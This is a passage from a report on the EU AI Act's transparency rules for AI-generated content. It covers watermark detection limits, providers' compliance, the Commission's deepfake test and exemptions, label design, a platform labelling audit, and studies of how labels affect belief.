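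In their simulation, the detector confirmed the mark in only 24% of marked 200-token texts after light edits, and two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed 90%. The Code's 200-token threshold determines when a provider must apply a watermark, but lightly edited texts of that length are often too short for a detector to confirm one. When Delbianco and colleagues calibrated the detector on unedited texts and then gave it edited ones, it wrongly reported "not supported" for at least 80% of the marked texts.

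The simulation used artificial token sequences instead of real language, so the percentages could differ in practice. The proposal is still a good answer to the criticism that the law demands the impossible, because it replaces a promise of detection with a stated error rate. Someone independent would still need to check that rate.

### What providers had done by 2 December 2026

In early December, when the grace period for older systems ended, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks and signed metadata, including many from before August. It warned that text from six older models might not reliably carry the watermark under some non-default settings. A supervisor would have to decide whether fixing this is technically feasible.

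In August, Anthropic promised a text detector "soon". By December the detector was available only in a private preview, to selected companies and to eligible organisations such as regulators, media, researchers and educational institutions. The Code permits this restriction, but it disadvantages individuals. A university can apply for access to check a student's essay, but the student cannot run the same check to contest the result. Anthropic's checker for file metadata, however, is free and open to anyone.

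Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. In July, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) pointed to a research demo of a detector for images made with Meta AI. OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier and explained in 2024 why it was holding it back. Its reasons included the number of false accusations at scale and the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI has now committed to watermarking free-form text of 200 tokens or more.

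## Labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text about public matters

A machine-readable mark helps only people who check for it. The labels that deployers owe under Article 50(4) are for everyone else.

### The four-part test for deepfakes

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that someone has made or altered with AI. The European Commission divides the rest of the definition into four conditions, and content is a deepfake only if it meets all of them:

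- Resemblance: the content is highly similar to its subject, though it need not be identical.
- Existing: the subject exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed".
- Type of subject: it is a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entities" here means animals and other living things.
- False appearance: a person would wrongly take the content to be authentic (for example, a recording of a real human being) or truthful (factually correct).

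An AI-generated video of a politician giving a speech meets all four conditions. An AI-generated picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not, even though the tower is real, because sphinxes do not exist and nobody would mistake the scene for a real one.

The Act uses the phrase "existing persons", which could mean only real, identifiable people. The Commission reads it more broadly, so that a realistic video of an invented eyewitness describing an invented flood is also a deepfake. This suits the purpose of the rule, since an invented witness can mislead as many people as a copy of a real one. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a company fined over a video of an invented person could reasonably ask a court to read the word more narrowly.

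The duty to label a deepfake applies even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. Employees would think they were watching the real chief executive, even if the company meant well and the results were accurate.

The test also differs from the one for chatbots, which depends on what an average member of the audience would notice. For deepfakes, the deployer must consider everyone likely to see the content, including children and people with little digital experience. Fooling only some of them can be enough to meet the test. But the deployer does not have to anticipate every later repost, so a video made for a subscribers-only page does not count as public just because someone might copy it.

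Whether content is a deepfake also depends on context. Film audiences do not expect every background to be real, so AI-generated scenery behind real actors is not a deepfake, but an AI-generated actor usually is. An advertisement can show a real car in an AI-generated landscape without a label, as long as it does not mislead people about the car. An AI image needs a label if it makes a product look better than it is. Colour correction or the removal of a passer-by usually does not make a photograph a deepfake, though substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may.

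### Films, satire and other creative works

A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works. The deployer must still disclose them, but can do so without spoiling the work. Such works include a film with a digital replica of a dead actor and a humorous image that criticises a politician's decisions.

The word "evidently" keeps the lighter rule narrow, because the audience must be able to recognise the kind of work from its style, its setting or their own expectations. A work that both informs and entertains falls under the ordinary labelling rule. The Commission does not allow the lighter treatment for a synthetic influencer demonstrating a sponsored product, or for realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media.

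Under the Code, the disclosure can appear beside a video on a website, on a cinema ticket, in an exhibition leaflet, or in the opening or end credits. But the Code also requires disclosure no later than the first exposure, so a film-maker who relies on end credits alone risks disclosing too late.

### Text on matters of public interest

The labelling duty covers only text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group can read it, even if they have to pay. Neither a chatbot's news summary for a single user nor a notice on a company's internal network counts as published.

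"Public interest" covers politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments that merit public debate. The rule applies to AI-written storm warnings and to AI-written investor reports on listed companies' websites. It does not apply to fantasy novels or to most advertising copy, unless the advertising makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

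A deployer can omit the label if it meets two conditions. The first is human review or editorial control. A reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes checking the facts. An editor must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It is not enough to run a spellcheck, have another AI system review the text, sign it off quickly, or have an editorial policy that nobody applies to it.

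The second condition is that a person or organisation holds ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants readers to be able to easily find out who that is and how to contact them.

The exemption also stops applying if an AI system changes the substance of an article after an editor has approved it. A newspaper that automatically generates summaries of its approved articles therefore has to review the summaries as well, or label them.

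Ministries, research centres and companies' compliance departments can use the exemption, as well as the press. Media companies that sign the Code can rely on their existing editorial standards. Other signatories need a policy that names the person responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they do not have to document the review of each text. An authority that suspects a website of publishing articles without reviewing them may therefore find little evidence either way.

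### What the label looks like

Signatories of the Code can use the EU icon or an equivalent label of their own. The main element must be the capital letters "AI", unless national language law requires a different abbreviation. People must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything or looking for it.

On a video, the label must appear at the beginning, again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. For text, the label can go near the headline. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start, in the language of the recording or in English, with reminders in long recordings where appropriate. If the listener's device has a screen, a visual label must appear there too.

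The EU icon is optional, free to use and available in three variants:

| Variant | Intended use |
|---|---|
| "AI" with the word "GENERATED" | Content made entirely by AI |
| "AI" with the word "MODIFIED" | Content partly altered by AI |
| "AI" alone | A basic icon to which the deployer can add text or an interactive layer |

The European Commission had the designs tested on users in several member states. People noticed all of them, but the versions with a word were significantly clearer. Even so, the Code only encourages signatories to say whether AI generated or modified the content. A label that reads only "AI" complies, although viewers cannot tell from it whether the whole scene is invented or only one face has changed.

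### Private individuals and platforms

The European Commission applies the exclusion for purely personal, non-professional use even to individuals who post their deepfakes on social media, whatever the size of their audience. The exclusion ends when the activity is professional or regularly brings in money, so an influencer who earns a living from videos has to label any deepfakes in them.

The labelling duty also does not cover platforms that only carry other people's content, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels and marks. A platform that uses an AI system to make its own advertisements is a deployer of that system.

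As a result, a deepfake of a politician could reach millions of people without anyone having a duty under Article 50(4) to label it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly fills this gap. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public health. The possible measures it lists include prominent markings on realistic fake images, audio and video, and a tool that lets users flag such content themselves.

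The DSA's measure applies regardless of who posted the content or what technique they used, including ordinary editing software. But the DSA lets platforms choose other effective ways of reducing the risk instead of labelling. If a platform offers a suitable labelling tool, deployers can use it to meet their own duty under the AI Act, but they remain responsible for the result.

An unlawful deepfake remains unlawful even if it is labelled or falls under the personal-use exclusion. Misleading advertising, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent are illegal under other laws, and the AI Omnibus added a ban on such intimate images to the AI Act. Deployers must also respect data protection, copyright and people's rights over their image and voice, including in satire and art.

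### How often platforms label deepfakes

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube shortly after Article 50 took effect. At the end of August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts using 20 search terms, 15 on subjects linked to systemic risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and 5 on AI itself. Three of the researchers annotated a random subsample of 500 posts, applying the Commission's four-part test from the perspective of a viewer with low digital literacy.

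They identified 75 deepfakes. Of the 43 from the risk-related searches, only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. Labels were much more common on posts from the AI-related searches, perhaps because people who mention AI in a caption are more willing to label their work. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

On 21 September, the researchers tested automatic labelling. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to the platforms. After 24 hours, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had a label:

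| Platform | Labelled uploads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals of their AI origin, so the platforms missed many files they could have identified. They also stripped most of these signals during processing, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. If someone downloads a clip from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore have fewer signals to detect.

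The results still suggest progress. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads, though that test used tools from just three companies.

The 33% figure is based on only 43 posts, so the true rate for similar content could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%. The researchers counted posts as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The figure also doesn't show how many deployers broke the law, because the posts dated back as far as August 2023 and some creators may have been private individuals. It does give an idea of how often people encounter deepfakes on these subjects without a platform label.

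### What labels do to belief

Labels modestly reduce belief in posts with misleading AI-generated images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

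The size of the effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, a label that said only that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while one that described the content as manipulated reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. The Code's label is of this weaker kind, since it discloses how the content was made and deliberately gives no indication of whether to trust it.

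A label may have no effect on how persuasive an argument is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, 92% of participants believed what they had been told about the author, so disbelief in the labels does not explain the result.

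These findings are compatible. A photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, so learning that AI made it removes most of its value as evidence, but an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it. The experiment on political chatbots described earlier is consistent with this, since an AI label made practically no difference to persuasion.

Even for video, however, a clear warning does not cancel a deepfake's effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer apparently admitted to eating meat. Some participants learned beforehand that the video was a deepfake.

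In the second experiment, participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who received a specific warning. In a control group that could not hear the confession, it was −0.29. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Across the three experiments, about half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

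The fictional setting may partly explain this. Participants judged an invented official from an invented video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial effect in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. The video showed a fake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning explained about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second, after allowing for the other factor tested. Warned participants still gave higher guilt ratings than people who had seen no video, even when a voiceover said the witness had fraud convictions.

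The warnings in these studies were also much harder to miss than a small icon. Spearing and colleagues showed a warning that the content was likely to be false, on its own, for at least five seconds. An "AI" label in the corner of a video will probably have less effect.

### Do unlabelled fakes become more believable?

People who get used to labels may assume that anything without one is real, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Spearing and colleagues cite research that found this effect, but also studies in which warnings about AI made people more suspicious of everything, including true information. Their own experiments cannot resolve this because each participant saw only one deepfake.

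Clark and Lewandowsky found some evidence that general warnings about deepfakes create general suspicion. A reminder that deepfakes exist lowered participants' average guilt rating after a real video from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not make them significantly more likely to call the video fake. Labels on individual items are therefore preferable to blanket warnings, but they must be accurate. When the researchers falsely described the real video as a deepfake, the share of participants who relied on it to find the official guilty fell from 90% to 66%.

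Wittenberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI label made people less likely to believe news headlines, whether true or false, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole story. A publisher of accurate AI-assisted articles therefore has a commercial reason to avoid the label. Under Article 50(4), the lawful way to avoid it is to have someone check the article properly.

### The dispute over the duty

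The most obvious objection is that fraudsters and propagandists will ignore the rule, while honest companies label harmless deepfakes such as greetings from their chief executives. The missing label may even make the deceptive fakes more convincing.

The best reply is that authorities can enforce the duty without proving that a company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. If a company publishes AI-generated customer testimonials without a label, an authority has to show that the company used AI to make a deepfake and failed to disclose it. The provider's machine-readable mark can help prove the first point. The duty is useful against identifiable businesses but does little against anonymous or foreign operators whom the authorities cannot find.

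Critics can also object that a label shifts the burden to viewers, who must discount what they have seen once they know a video is synthetic. Many participants in the warning experiments failed to do so. This is a good reason not to treat labels as a substitute for removing unlawful content, but a weaker reason to do without them. In the bribery experiment, 87% of unwarned viewers relied on the deepfake to find the official guilty, compared with 47% of those who received a specific warning.

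The text exemption draws the opposite criticism, that the duty is too weak. A website can publish large numbers of AI-written articles without telling its readers, as long as people review them. Defenders of the exemption argue that news readers need accurate facts and someone to hold responsible more than they need to know which tool wrote the sentences. That argument is persuasive if the review happens. A simple record of who checked each article, and when, would make the exemption much easier to police, but the Code does not require one.

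Defenders also expect labels to set a norm. If agencies, broadcasters and public bodies all use the same icon, they argue, people will learn what it means and platforms will have a common design to adopt. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that guidance under the DSA could recommend the EU icon to platforms, whose labels currently differ in wording, placement and visibility. Platforms' rules also differ. When the researchers checked in August, X did not require creators to label AI content, and Instagram's requirement did not cover images.
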